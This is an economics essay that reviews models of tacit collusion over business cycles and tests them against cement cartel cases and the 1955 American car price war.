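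Afrouzi also used a survey of firms in New Zealand that asked managers for their expectations, which is more direct than inferring them from past data. Markups were higher where expected growth was higher, as tacit collusion implies. This did not fit the rival theory, in which firms that expect growth charge less now to build a customer base. The result supports the collusion mechanism, though one survey in one small country can't settle how firms elsewhere behave.

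The rival theory still matters for reading the evidence because it can produce the opposite pattern without collusion. In Bagwell's model of such markets, buyers can't see current prices before they choose a seller, so they go by reputation. A firm gains most from a reputation for low prices when demand is about to grow, so it keeps its prices low in booms. Bagwell concludes that if growth comes in persistent phases, markups that fall in booms more likely come from customer markets than from collusion.

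### How much the future counts

In the models so far, the discount factor is fixed and demand varies. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, instead keeps demand constant and lets the discount factor take a new random value in every period. It might change mainly because the interest rate does, but also because of changes in the chance that the product becomes obsolete or in the time it takes to detect cheating.

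Firms can sustain a higher price today when today's discount factor is higher, but they can't sustain as high a price when the discount factor is volatile, even if its average stays the same. Suppose two firms each earn 50 at the monopoly price of 10. With a constant discount factor of 0.55, they can always charge that price. If the discount factor is 0.7 half the time and 0.4 the other half, they can still charge 10 in the high periods, but in the low periods they can charge only about 5.5 and earn 40 each. If it swings between 0.8 and 0.3, the price in the low periods falls to 2.9 and each firm's profit to 25. Profit in the high periods can't rise to make up for this, because it is already at the monopoly level. The lower average profit also weakens the threat of punishment in every period.

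Persistence also matters less for the discount factor than for demand. High demand makes collusion harder if it comes now and easier if it comes later, so a lasting rise has opposing effects. A high discount factor makes collusion easier in both cases. However, Dal Bó assumed that each period's discount factor is independent of the last and warned that the results might not hold for every other pattern.

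If interest rates rise in booms, firms discount the future more heavily just when the gain from cheating is large. The effect is tiny if firms retaliate quickly. A rise in the annual rate from 2% to 8% lowers the monthly discount factor only from 0.998 to 0.994. If retaliation takes a year, the relevant discount factor falls from 0.98 to 0.93, which could make collusion unsustainable in an industry with a dozen or so firms.

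Lenhard (2021), in *Cartel Stability in Times of Low Interest Rates*, identifies a second effect of cheap credit. A firm that wants to take its rivals' customers may first have to borrow and invest, and low interest rates make that cheaper. Lenhard finds that cartels are most stable when rates are low or high and least stable in between, and reports supporting evidence from 615 firms.

A lasting change in growth can affect collusion in the same way as a change in interest rates. Dou, Ji and Wu (2019), in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Price War Risks*, model an economy in which long-run consumption growth sometimes declines. When it does, the future profits that firms would protect by colluding shrink, so firms become effectively more impatient and undercut each other more readily. The resulting price wars narrow profit margins, which makes the original shock worse. The effect is weaker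 in industries with more capacity for radical innovation, where the temptation to undercut responds less to the growth outlook.

### What limited capacity changes

All these models let a cheat serve the entire market, but a cement plant or an oil refinery has too little capacity to do that. Limited capacity reduces the gain from cheating, since the cheat soon runs out of goods to sell. It also weakens the punishment. If rivals flood the market at a price of zero but can't supply everyone, the punished firm can still sell to the remaining buyers.

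Staiger and Wolak kept the independent shocks and let firms choose their capacity in each period before they knew demand. If demand turns out so high that the firms together can't meet it at the monopoly price, no firm gains by undercutting, so collusion survives the largest booms. As Knittel and Lepore explain the model, the type of price war depends on how much capacity is idle. When little is idle, firms lower their prices together. When more is idle, they stop cooperating and choose their prices at random, and one firm undercuts the other. Bernhardt and Rastad also describe price wars in this model as less likely when demand is very high, but they say the same of very low demand, with price wars most likely in between.

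In that model, each period's demand is independent of the last, so the severity of future punishment doesn't depend on the current state. It does in Haltiwanger and Harrington's known cycle, to which Fabra added fixed capacities. Suppose the two firms in the four-period example can each produce 7 units. At the peak, each sells 6 units at a price of 12 and earns 72, and a cheat could sell only one more, for a gain of 12. At the trough, each sells 4 units at a price of 8, and a cheat could sell three more, for a gain of 24, so idle capacity makes cheating more tempting when demand is low.

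Punishment also changes with demand. Even if its rival sold 7 units at a price of zero during the peak, the punished firm could sell its own 7 units at a price of 10 and earn 70. It would lose only 2 compared with colluding, whereas at the trough it would lose 11.75. The threat is therefore weakest at the peak, and a firm that cheats as demand rises faces that weak punishment first.

| Discount factor needed for the monopoly price | Trough | Rising | Peak | Falling |
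|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited capacity | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Capacity of 7 units each | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

With limited capacity, collusion is now hardest at the trough, where it had been easiest. At equal demand, it is now harder when demand is rising than when it is falling. Fabra proves that there is always one level of capacity at which this pattern switches. Below that level, firms first become unable to charge the monopoly price at the trough or in the upswing, and above it, at the peak or in the downswing. In this example the switch comes at 10 units per firm, enough for a single firm to serve most of the market even at the peak.

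The switching point varies with the form of demand. Fabra calculated it for an eight-period cycle in which demand at a price of zero ranged from 160 to 200 units. When demand shifted by the same amount at every price, the switch came at about 45 units per firm, however fast demand rose or fell. When demand changed by the same proportion at every price, the switch came at 57 units for a symmetrical cycle, 71 when demand rose slowly and 81 when it fell slowly. An economist would therefore need to know a lot about an industry before saying which side of the switching point it was on.

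Colluding firms may also choose how much capacity to build with the agreement in mind. In Knittel and Lepore's model, two firms each build a plant once, knowing the demand cycle, and then compete on price. If capacity is cheap, they build more than they need, because spare capacity strengthens the threat of a price war. Prices then behave much as Haltiwanger and Harrington predicted. If capacity is expensive, keeping spare plant as a threat costs too much, so the firms build little, which limits what either could gain by cheating. At equal demand, the price is then generally lower when demand is rising than when it is falling. Severe price wars can break out when demand is lowest, while prices stay high at the peak. If the cost of capacity is between these extremes, the pattern can differ from one part of the cycle to another.

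Knittel and Lepore get the same prices even when firms can change their capacity, as long as doing so takes long enough and involves a fixed cost. Their examples of such industries include electricity, where demand cycles daily but adding capacity can take more than 18 months, and oil refining.

Economists have tested for collusion by checking whether prices are higher when firms expect demand to rise. But colluding firms with little spare capacity may not show this pattern, or may show the reverse. If colluding firms have agreed to build too little capacity, their plants run nearly full, and an investigator who takes capacity as given may conclude that scarcity alone explains the high prices.

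### Sellers who fear a bad year

Bernhardt and Rastad's model of country cartels returns to the older view that slumps threaten collusion. Risk aversion and high fixed costs together make cheating more tempting in a slump, even though demand shocks are independent over time and a slump therefore doesn't change the outlook for demand.

These two features also make punishment harsher, since once the agreement ends, a member earns only competitive profits in later slumps. In the earlier example, two members earn 16 each in a slump and 64 in a boom, and value profit at its cube root. Suppose slumps and booms are equally likely, and cheating leads to competition in output from then on. Without fixed costs, the members need a discount factor of 0.56 to restrict output fully in the boom and 0.45 in the slump. With a fixed cost of 14, they need only 0.31 in the boom and 0.44 in the slump.

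Collusion is now harder to sustain in the slump than in the boom, but mainly because it has become so much easier to sustain in the boom. In the slump, the greater temptation and the greater fear of punishment almost cancel out. Bernhardt and Rastad show that temptation outweighs fear if demand is low enough. More risk aversion or higher fixed costs then make collusion harder in deep slumps and easier in strong booms. They find that collusion is easiest at intermediate demand, which they note is the opposite of what they take Staiger and Wolak's model to predict.

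They suggest that private firms may behave the same way if their managers are risk-averse, or if the firms carry so much debt that a bad year could force them into liquidation. An industry's finances would then matter as much as its demand.

### Predictions to hold against the evidence

No single observation distinguishes between all these models. High prices in a boom fit several of them, and in markets where firms choose output, the price can rise with demand even while collusion weakens. The most informative comparison is between two periods with the same demand, one when demand is expected to rise and one when it is expected to fall, in an industry whose spare capacity is known. The table gives each model's main assumption and the evidence that would support it. The predictions apply only to firms close to the limit of the collusion they can sustain.

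| Model | Main assumption | When collusion is hardest | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotemberg and Saloner | Independent, visible demand shocks; ample capacity | High demand | Lower markups at high demand, whatever its recent direction |
| Green and Porter | Firms can't observe demand or each other's output | After an unexpected, unseen fall in demand | Temporary price wars that nobody's cheating caused |
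| Haltiwanger and Harrington | Known demand cycle; ample capacity | At the peak or while demand is falling | At equal demand, a lower price on the way down |
| Kandori | Demand shocks that persist | High demand, for some combinations of patience and number of firms | Prices that move against demand even when good months come in runs |
| Bagwell and Staiger | Phases of fast and slow growth, with temporary shocks inside them | Slow phases, if growth is positively correlated; brief surges in any phase | Higher prices in long expansions, with dips in unusually busy periods |
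| Afrouzi | Output keeps rising for a while after a shock | When firms expect output to fall | Markups that peak before output |
| Dal Bó | Constant demand; changing discount factor | When interest rates are high or volatile | Lower prices at such times, with no change in demand |
| Staiger and Wolak | Independent shocks; capacity chosen before demand is known | When firms have idle capacity | Joint price cuts when little capacity is idle, undercutting when more is |
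| Fabra | Known cycle; fixed capacity | With tight capacity, at the trough or while demand is rising; otherwise as in Haltiwanger and Harrington | A weak point that moves from upswing to downswing as capacity grows |
| Knittel and Lepore | Known cycle; firms choose long-lasting capacity | Depends on the cost of capacity | At equal demand, a lower price on the way up if capacity is expensive, and on the way down if it is cheap |
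| Bernhardt and Rastad | Independent shocks; risk-averse sellers with fixed costs, who choose output | Very low and very high demand | Output furthest above the monopoly level at both extremes |

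## Cement prices and cement cartels

Economists on both sides of the dispute have used cement as evidence. Scherer singled out cement as an industry whose cartel had repeatedly broken up in recessions, so Rotemberg and Saloner checked whether its prices fitted the folklore that collusion breaks down in slumps. To their surprise, the real price of cement tended to rise in recessions and fall in booms.

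### Why cement makes a good test

Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2015), in *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse*, explain why cement producers form cartels so often. One firm's standard cement is much like another's, so the firms have only one price to agree on, and a firm that undercuts the others can easily win their customers. Cement is expensive to truck relative to its value, so each area usually has few suppliers. New firms seldom enter because they would need a source of limestone and a costly plant. Builders buy about the same amount at any likely price, since cement is a small part of the cost of a building. Brunette (2022), in *A Re-evaluation of the Estimated Overcharge by the South African Cement Cartel*, cites an estimate that it makes up about 2% of that cost.

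Cement's capacity and demand also fit the models. A producer can't enlarge a plant quickly, and its cost per tonne rises fast when a kiln runs below capacity. Demand follows construction, which rises and falls with the business cycle. Builders plan projects well ahead, so cement producers can foresee much of the demand. Such demand is closer to the known cycle in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model than to the independent shocks in Rotemberg and Saloner's.

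### American prices from 1947 to 1981

Rotemberg and Saloner took the average American price of portland cement, the ordinary kind, for each year from 1947 to 1981. They divided it by an index of either general producer prices or construction material prices, and estimated how growth in this real price varied with growth in national output. Unexplained price movements tended to carry over from one year to the next, so they also ran each regression with a correction for this.

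| Cement price relative to | Corrected for carry-over | Coefficient on output growth | Standard error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer prices | No | −0.438 | 0.236 | 10% |
| Producer prices | Yes | −0.456 | 0.197 | 15% |
| Construction materials | No | −0.875 | 0.161 | 48% |
| Construction materials | Yes | −0.816 | 0.149 | 52% |

A coefficient of −0.875 means when output grew one percentage point faster, the real price of cement grew 0.875 points more slowly. On that estimate, the price would rise by 3.8% in a year without growth and fall by 2.3% in a year like 1955, when output grew by 7%. The actual price fell in the expansion years 1955 and 1959 and rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958. Both corrected coefficients are statistically significant at the 5% level.

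Rotemberg and Saloner did not consider these results conclusive, for two reasons. First, demand for cement might follow national output only loosely. Growth in cement output was correlated with growth in the economy (0.69) and in construction (0.77), but that doesn't prove that cement is more cyclical than the average industry. Second, the regressions left out other influences on the price, such as capacity. If producers open new plants in booms, the extra supply could lower the price. They argued, however, that firms build in response to demand and would be unlikely to build so much in a boom that the new supply more than offset the rise in demand.

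The choice of price index also matters. The two uncorrected regressions differ only in the index, so the gap of about 0.44 between their coefficients measures how much faster construction material prices rose than producer prices in general for each extra point of output growth. Half of the larger coefficient therefore comes from other building materials becoming more expensive in booms. Cement still became cheaper in booms relative to producer prices in general, but output growth explains only 10% to 15% of the variation in that relative price.

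### Rising and falling demand in 25 regions

The growth of national output doesn't show whether cement producers expected their own demand to rise or fall. Sukharomana (1998) took up this question in a doctoral dissertation, *Oligopolistic pricing over the deterministic market demand cycle*, using data on 25 regional American markets from 1974 to 1989. Rosenbaum and Sukharomana (2001) published an article with the same title.

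Sukharomana divided the demand cycles into booms and busts and treated future demand as known, because construction takes planning and time. Sukharomana used three-stage least squares, which estimates demand and supply together, because price and demand affect each other. The estimated prices fitted Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction that, at equal demand, colluding firms may charge less in a bust than in a boom, and Sukharomana took this as support for tacit collusion.

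The evidence from profits was weaker. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, profits can peak before demand does if the firms cannot hold the monopoly price at the top of the cycle. In the earlier four-period example with a discount factor of 0.53, each firm earns 50 while demand is rising and only about 48 at the peak. Sukharomana found early profit peaks in some of the markets, but judged that the profit results weakened the price evidence for tacit collusion and that strong support for it needed further study. A market where profits and demand peak together could still be collusive if its firms are more patient.

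The same firms could produce both Sukharomana's result and Rotemberg and Saloner's regressions, although the two seem to contradict each other. In the same four-period example, the price at a given level of demand is higher when demand is rising than when it is falling. Yet the price falls by about 1.5 on average when demand grows, because it drops sharply at the peak, and rises by the same amount on average when demand shrinks. A regression of price changes on demand changes would therefore give a negative coefficient, as Rotemberg and Saloner's did.

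Limited capacity makes Sukharomana's result harder to interpret. Fabra describes cement as an industry with tight capacity constraints, and her model implies that collusion in such an industry should be harder while demand is rising. She notes that other economists had suspected this before anyone worked out the theory, including Iwand and Rosenbaum (1991) in *Pricing strategies in supergames with capacity constraints*, an earlier study of American cement. Sukharomana's prices suggested the opposite. Perhaps the regional producers had more spare capacity than Fabra assumed, or perhaps something other than weaker collusion lowered prices in the busts.

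### Other reasons for the price to move

Fuel is one possibility. Cement kilns use a great deal of energy, and Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017), in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry*, found from 30 years of American data that when fuel adds a dollar to the cost of a tonne of cement, producers raise the price by more than a dollar. Oil prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80, and recessions followed. Cement would have become more expensive in those recessions even if demand had no effect on collusion, and Rotemberg and Saloner's regressions had no cost variable to allow for this. Higher oil prices also raised the price indices that they divided cement prices by, but probably by less, since few products take as much fuel to make as cement.

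New capacity can also lower prices by more than Rotemberg and Saloner's reply suggests, at least over several years. Leone, Macchiavello and Reed report in *The Falling Price of Cement in Africa* that Africa had the highest average cement price of any continent in 2011, and that this price had fallen by 35% by 2017. They attribute the fall to lower production costs and to a rapid increase in the number of producers, which lowered markups. A long construction boom that attracts new firms could lower the price in the same way, even if the established firms' temptation to cheat did not change.

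Foreign competition changed the American market during the years that Sukharomana studied. Dunne, Klimek and Schmitz (2010), in *Does Foreign Competition Spur Productivity?*, report that foreign producers began offering cement far below American prices in the mid-1980s. According to an earlier version of their paper (2009), imports were 20% to 30% of American production from then on, after being almost zero for most of the century. American plants' productivity fell in the 1960s and 1970s but then began to grow strongly, which would have lowered their costs. Prices could therefore have been low during a regional bust in the mid-1980s for reasons unrelated to the outlook for demand. Rotemberg and Saloner's data end in 1981, before imports surged.

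The threat of imports can affect prices even when no imports arrive. Salvo (2004), in *Inferring Conduct under the Threat of Entry*, showed that this threat can make a cartel look competitive. Economists can rarely observe what it costs a firm to produce one more unit, so in the standard test they infer both this cost and collusion from how prices respond to demand. If firms compete and their unit cost is constant, the price stays at cost when demand grows, whereas a cartel free to charge the monopoly price would usually raise it.

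In Salvo's example, buyers take q units at a price of 16 − q/10 and the domestic cartel's unit cost is 4, so the monopoly price is 10. If importers can supply any amount at 6, the cartel charges 6 to keep them out and sells 100 units. If demand then grows so that buyers take q units at a price of 20 − q/10, the monopoly price rises to 12, but the cartel still charges 6. An economist who sees the same price in both periods would conclude that the firms compete and that their cost is 6, although a third of the price is profit.

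Salvo found this problem in Brazil. Around 1990 the government lifted price controls and opened the country to trade, and the threat of imports began to limit the price of cement. The standard test put markups close to zero, but Salvo calculated costs directly from input prices, the amounts needed to make cement and the routes from plants to buyers, and found that the true markups were 40% to 65% of the producers' price. Shipping records also showed that plants supplied the markets nearest to them but held back from adjoining ones, even where extra sales would have been very profitable, which suggests that the firms had tacitly divided up the country.

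When the threat of imports caps the price, a cartel's price follows the exchange rate and the cost of foreign cement. A boom that strengthens the currency makes imports cheaper, so the cartel has to cut its price even if no member wants to cheat. The cap also makes booms slightly less dangerous to collusion, because profits rise less when the price can't rise with demand. If two firms share the market in Salvo's example, and high and low demand are equally likely each period, they need a discount factor of at least 0.56 to charge the monopoly price in the boom but only 0.54 to charge the capped price.

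### How the German cartel ended

Unlike prices alone, court records can show when an agreement ended and which firm ended it. Harrington and colleagues used such records and about 500,000 transactions to study a German cement cartel that operated from at least 1991 until February 2002. Its members were the six largest producers, which owned 86% of the country's capacity in 2005. They ran four regional cartels with fixed sales quotas, based mostly on each firm's past market share, and reported their production to the industry's trade association so they could check on one another.

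One member, Readymix, had invested heavily in a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin, expecting reunification to bring years of construction in eastern Germany. The plant's kiln capacity grew from 1.4 million tonnes a year in 1993 to 2.4 million in 1999, but its quota reflected the capacity of the old state-owned plants. Readymix began to cheat while construction was still growing. Dyckerhoff, another member, estimated that Readymix concealed about 4 million of the 10.4 million tonnes that Rüdersdorf produced from 1993 to 1997. Readymix put the excess at 2.9 million.

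The cartel survived the discovery. Readymix compensated other members, for example by transferring 70,500 tonnes of its annual quota to Schwenk for 1999 to 2001, and apparently returned to its quota. This left Rüdersdorf with idle capacity just as demand collapsed. New buildings in eastern Germany fell from about 65,000 in 1997 to 34,000 in 2002. In November 2001, Readymix announced that it would supply its own concrete plants in the south, which had been buying from other members. It did so in February 2002 and openly cut its list prices sharply. Its average list price that year was about €45 a tonne, below the €63 that customers of the other members had paid after discounts in 2001. The others responded with larger discounts, and by 2003 their prices after discounts had fallen further than Readymix's.

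Harrington and colleagues blame the combination of new capacity and falling demand, and they built a model to show how a firm could willingly join a cartel and later wreck it. In one version, four firms with a discount factor of 0.7 share a market equally. If the whole market yields a profit of 100 per period, each firm earns 25, and colluding forever is worth 83 to each. A firm that has secretly built enough capacity to serve 90% of the market could earn 90 by cheating once, so it cheats if it expects demand to stay flat. If demand grows by 25%, colluding is worth 104, so the firm keeps colluding. Before it knows whether demand will grow, it keeps to the agreement if the chance of growth is at least about 20%. A firm able to serve only 60% of the market would keep to the agreement whether or not demand grew.

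The German case supports the view that slumps threaten collusion, but only when combined with idle capacity and rigid quotas. Capacity built for a boom had already led Readymix to cheat before the slump, and the cartel lasted about four years into the downturn. Rotemberg and Saloner's argument that high current demand tempts firms to cheat doesn't fit the final breakup, since demand was low at the time. The breakup fits better with a poor outlook for construction, which made future collusion less valuable, and with idle capacity, which raised the gain from cheating.

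In *The East German Cement Cartel*, Blum disputes that the cartel had raised prices at all. Blum attributes the 2002 price fall to three overlapping developments: the announced end of the quotas, one firm's price war to fill its plants, and the decline in construction. Using data from one producer, Blum finds that the relationship between demand and prices from 1995 to 2001 also explains prices in 2002, and concludes that the eastern quotas had been ineffective. If so, their end is weak evidence of when successful collusion breaks down.

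Harrington and colleagues' larger data set suggests the opposite. They estimate that prices after discounts fell by about €16 a tonne, comparing the same buyers and plants before and after the break. However, when they also allow for construction activity and energy costs, the estimates for 2000 and 2001 are already about €14 below the level of 1993 to 1997. Those two estimates are too imprecise to show that prices had fallen by then, but they are compatible with Blum's argument that weak demand contributed.

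### South Africa's price war and its second cartel

The South African cartel first broke down for a different reason, the loss of its legal exemption. Cement producers had colluded legally since the 1940s under this government exemption. *Commission refers collusion case against Natal Portland Cement Cimpor Proprietary Limited*, by the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, explains that they sold their cement through joint sales companies, which divided the proceeds by quota. A producer therefore had little to gain by selling more than its share. The competition authority withdrew the exemption in 1995 and required the cartel to end by September 1996.

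The producers tried to continue colluding in secret. According to the Competition Appeal Court's judgment in *Competition Commission of South Africa v NPC-Cimpor (Pty) Limited and Others* (2020), they met in December 1995 and agreed on market shares of 42% to 43% for PPC, 35% to 36% for Alpha (later AfriSam) and 22% to 23% for Lafarge. PPC accepted slightly less than the 43% it had averaged over the previous decade. In 1996, it exceeded its agreed share and a price war broke out, which the court attributed mainly to PPC's aggressive competition. With the joint sales companies gone, a firm could keep the money from extra sales, so the gain from cheating would have risen even if demand had stayed the same.

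The war lasted until 1998, when the producers met near Port Shepstone and restored their old market shares. The Competition Tribunal later found that the war had hurt PPC, Lafarge and AfriSam financially, according to BusinessLIVE's *Cartel case against cement company dismissed* (2019). Unlike the price wars in Green and Porter's model, this one followed actual cheating, and the members ended it by negotiation.

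*Summary of Cement Cross Border Cartel in SACU*, by the UN trade body UNCTAD, says the producers no longer trusted each other after the price war. They began sending monthly sales figures to an industry institute, whose auditors returned combined totals from which each firm could work out its own market share. A PPC executive testified that without this exchange, monitoring market shares would have "largely been guesswork". The producers also agreed to raise prices every January and July, with PPC going first.

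This second cartel lasted about a decade. Brunette notes that some authors think it may have ended because of the surge in demand for the 2010 football World Cup, which would fit Rotemberg and Saloner's argument. But the competition authority had opened an investigation in June 2008 and raided the producers' offices in June 2009. PPC applied for leniency that August and had to stop submitting its sales figures. The producers could no longer check on one another, and PPC had begun giving evidence against the rest, so the cartel would probably have ended then even without a construction boom.

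## The American car price war of 1955

American carmakers sold far more cars in 1955 than in the year before or after, and sold them at lower prices. Rotemberg and Saloner treated this as a second case that supported their theory. They relied on a 1981 draft of Bresnahan's *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987), in which he concluded that the carmakers had colluded in 1954 and 1956 but competed in 1955.

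### A boom year between two weak ones

According to Rotemberg and Saloner, car production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% in 1956, while national output changed by −1% in 1954, +7% in 1955 and +2% in 1956. Their figures for national output match the OECD's *National Accounts* (2025), in which growth was −0.6%, 7.1% and 2.1%, making 1955 the fourth-fastest year of growth between 1948 and 2024.

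The 44% fall is wrong, since it would have left production at about 4.4 million cars in 1956, when the industry built 5.8 million. The true fall was 27%, both in Bresnahan's production figures and in the factory sales Cain compiled in *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*. The government's index of real car output, in DBnomics' *Real Auto Output, Quantity Indexes* (2024), rose by 45% and then fell by 25%.

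| | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars produced, model year (millions) | 5.51 | 7.94 | 5.80 |
| Factory sales, calendar year (millions) | 5.56 | 7.92 | 5.82 |
| Price of new cars relative to consumer prices in general | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Spending on other durable goods (billions of 1957 dollars) | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| Growth of national output | −0.6% | 7.1% | 2.1% |

(The 1955 model year ran from October 1954 to September 1955.)

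Even with the correction, 1955 stands out. Spending on other durable goods kept growing in 1956 while car production fell back, so general prosperity doesn't explain the surge. Stronger demand alone would not normally make cars cheaper either. The accounting profits of the five largest carmakers rose by about three quarters in 1955, but Bresnahan warned against treating this as evidence against a price war. Carmakers spread the cost of plants and new designs over many years, so any year of high sales looks profitable.

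### How to detect collusion without knowing costs

Bresnahan could not observe what each car cost to build, so the study relied on who made each car's closest substitutes. If two firms make nearly identical cars and compete, they push both prices down almost to cost. A single firm that makes both cars has no reason to undercut itself. If all the firms collude, who makes which car doesn't affect prices, because they set prices as one firm would.

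An example built on Bresnahan's model shows how large the difference can be. Cars differ only in quality, measured on a single scale. Each buyer buys either one new car or a used one, which has a quality of 8 and costs $640. The amount buyers would pay for one more unit of quality is spread evenly between $0 and $400. Building a car costs $10 times the square of its quality. Firms A and B make one small car each, and firm C makes two large ones.

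| Maker | Quality | Cost | Price if the firms compete | Price if they collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $1,000 | $1,029 | $1,220 |
| B | 11 | $1,210 | $1,268 | $1,525 |
| C | 14 | $1,960 | $2,214 | $2,500 |
| C | 15 | $2,250 | $2,559 | $2,845 |

Competition cuts the markup on A's car from $220 to $29 and on B's from $315 to $58. Firm C keeps about half of its markups because its two cars are close substitutes mainly for each other. If one firm made both small cars, their markups under competition would be $87 and $116, and the collusive prices would not change. Competition also raises the small cars' share of sales from 32% to 59%.

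The real industry had a similar structure. General Motors (GM) made most of the large cars, while GM, Ford, Chrysler and a few smaller firms all sold small ones. In 1955, buyers did shift towards smaller and cheaper cars.

For each year, Bresnahan collected the list prices, production and physical features of 80 to 85 car models. Quality can't be measured directly, so Bresnahan estimated it from a car's weight, length, horsepower, number of cylinders and body type. Bresnahan first assumed that all the firms colluded, and found the quality weights, tastes and costs that best matched the prices and quantities, then did the same assuming that the firms competed. Two further models served as checks. One treated every car as if a separate firm made it, and the other related prices to physical features, with no theory of how firms behave.

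### The results for each year

Bresnahan compared the four models in pairs using the Cox test, which assumes that one model is true and checks whether another can explain the first model's errors. A score above about 2 or below about −2 counts against the model assumed to be true. For 1956, collusion scored 1.2 when tested against competition, and competition scored −2.4 when tested against collusion. Collusion was the only model to pass every test in 1954 and 1956. In 1955 it failed all three of its tests, and only competition passed all of its own.

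Each year's test used only that year's cars, so high sales in 1955 could not by themselves have biased the result towards competition. The estimates of tastes and costs are also similar in all three years if the firms are assumed to have competed in 1955 and colluded in the other two. If they are assumed to have colluded throughout, some of the 1955 estimates differ from those for the other years by a factor of ten. But both assumptions fit the prices well. In 1955, competition explains 96% of the variation in prices between car models and collusion explains 92%. In 1956, competition explains 93% and collusion 96%.

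Bresnahan estimates that if the firms had gone on colluding in 1955, prices would have been about half a percent above the average of 1954 and 1956. The official price index for new cars, relative to other prices, was about 3% below that average. With collusion, the firms would have sold 7.1 million cars instead of 7.9 million. On these estimates, stronger demand accounts for nearly two thirds of the extra cars sold in 1955, and competition for the rest. Bresnahan does not give an average markup for each year.

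### Why one boom year is weak evidence

Rotemberg and Saloner interpret the results as support for the all-or-nothing version of their model, in which the price drops to the competitive level in booms. Bresnahan tested only full collusion and full competition, so the partial price cut predicted by the main version of their model might have looked like competition in his tests.

A price war raises output by itself, so the case also depends on whether demand for cars was high. Bresnahan's figure of 7.1 million suggests that it was, but that the boom was too small to matter much. If colluding firms had sold a quarter more cars at almost the same price, their profit before fixed costs would have been about a quarter higher. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, three equal firms that sold identical cars and expected ordinary years to follow would need a discount factor of about 0.72 to keep colluding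 through the boom, compared with 0.67 if demand never changed. The boom would have broken their agreement only if they discounted next year's profits at a rate between about 40% and 50%, and large carmakers presumably used a lower rate.

The timing is also awkward for the model, in which firms see demand before they set prices. According to a course page from Washington and Lee University (2018), GM came to announce its new models and tentative list prices first each autumn, and Ford and Chrysler followed. FRED's monthly *Index of Automobile Production, Passenger Cars for United States* was at 49 in October 1954, partly because factories change over to new models at that time of year, and did not peak until April 1955, at 162. Either the firms foresaw the boom or they changed their prices over the winter. Bresnahan's list prices date from mid-April, so they don't show which happened.

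Three years is also a small sample. If the firms had competed in one of them for reasons unrelated to demand, that year would still have had a one in three chance of being the boom year. The economy was also larger in 1956 than in 1955, yet collusion apparently returned. Rotemberg and Saloner's model can explain this only if demand for cars fell while the economy grew.

Haltiwanger and Harrington's model fits the same three years if the firms expected demand to fall after 1955, but the evidence that they did is mixed. Time's *Too Many Cars* reported that in the summer of 1955 many dealers feared they were making sales at the expense of future ones. But GM had just announced a $500 million expansion, and its president expressed confidence in the immediate future and in long-term growth.

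Green and Porter's model could also fit if the competition of 1955 was a delayed response to unexpectedly weak sales in 1954. But carmakers, unlike the firms in that model, had published figures on their rivals. Early in 1955 Time reported that R. L. Polk, a statistics firm, had counted 1,417,453 registrations of new Chevrolets (GM's main low-priced make) in 1954 and 1,400,440 of new Fords. Even these figures were open to dispute, since Ford complained that Chevrolet dealers had registered 56,802 cars in their own names, nearly 42,000 more than Ford dealers had. Without those cars, Ford would have come first.

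### The price cutting of 1953 and 1954

That dispute was part of a sales contest that had begun well before the boom. During the Korean War, the government had limited car production, prices and credit. Once the production caps ended in 1953, Ford and Chevrolet began a price and production war that lasted well into 1954, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Forward Looking*. Late in 1953, Time's *Too Many Cars?* described a fierce "price war" among dealers in Chicago, discounts of up to $500 on Long Island and a nationwide Ford campaign of "blitz sales". Time's *Trouble in Detroit* reported that dealers held 559,000 unsold new cars on 20 November, a record for the time of year. Chrysler had laid off about 9,200 workers, but GM and Ford planned to build more cars in early 1954 than they had a year before.

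The contest hurt the smaller firms most. Indie Auto's *Was the ‘Ford blitz’ to blame for the collapse of independent automakers?* (2025) quotes the writer Langworth, who blamed overproduction by Ford and GM for the independents' collapse but thought that one of them, Hudson, might have failed anyway.

All this fits the older view of price wars better than it fits Rotemberg and Saloner's, because prices fell while dealers were struggling to sell their stock. It also casts doubt on the finding that the firms colluded in 1954. Bresnahan used list prices and did not correct for dealers' discounts. If a carmaker presses its dealers to take more cars than they can sell at list price, buyers pay less while the list price stays the same. So the firms may have colluded on list prices in 1954 while competing hard on output, with dealers bearing much of the cost.

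Dealers were discounting in 1955 as well. Time reported that GM stepped in early that year to stop discounts from demoralizing the trade as they had in 1954, but GM had little success. By the summer, Time found some dealers making as little as $25 a car, Plymouths selling in New York at $450 below list price, and Ford dealers in Cleveland taking up to $1,000 off their most expensive models. So the difference between 1954 and 1955 may be that list prices became competitive too, after a year or more in which only dealers' prices had been. In that case the boom did not start the price war, though it may have made it worse.

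### New models, credit and stocks

Cars improved in 1955. Indie Auto's *1954 Chevrolet was beginning of the end for GM's brand hierarchy* (2024) explains that the 1954 Chevrolet had only a six-cylinder engine, while Ford had a V8. Chevrolet and Plymouth both offered V8s for the 1955 model year, according to RK Motors' *American Car Brands in the 1950s*. Better cars would help explain higher sales but not lower prices, unless they were also cheaper to build. Bresnahan's quality measure includes horsepower and cylinders but not styling, so a popular new design would look like a shift in demand.

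Easier credit could also have raised sales. Until 1952, federal rules required buyers to pay a third of the price up front and the rest within 18 months. By mid-1955, Time reported, buyers in most cities could pay little or nothing down and take three or even five years. Buyers also expected wage increases to make the 1956 models more expensive, and Time thought they were right. Both would encourage people to buy early, which could produce a one-year surge followed by a slump without any change in collusion. Early buying would not explain the lower prices, though sellers can also compete by offering generous loans, which list prices don't reflect.

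Bresnahan found little evidence that early buying in 1955 had reduced demand in 1956, although used cars competed more strongly with new ones that year. His test results did not change when he allowed for the number of similar used cars on the road. But his model still treats a car as something people buy afresh each year, and leaves out their expectations of future prices.

Part of the extra production went into stock. At mid-year dealers had about 842,000 cars on their lots or in transit, compared with 566,000 a year earlier, according to Time. In the DBnomics data, output rose by 45% in 1955 and final sales rose by 36%. Bresnahan used production to measure how many cars buyers wanted, which overstates demand in a year when stocks were growing.

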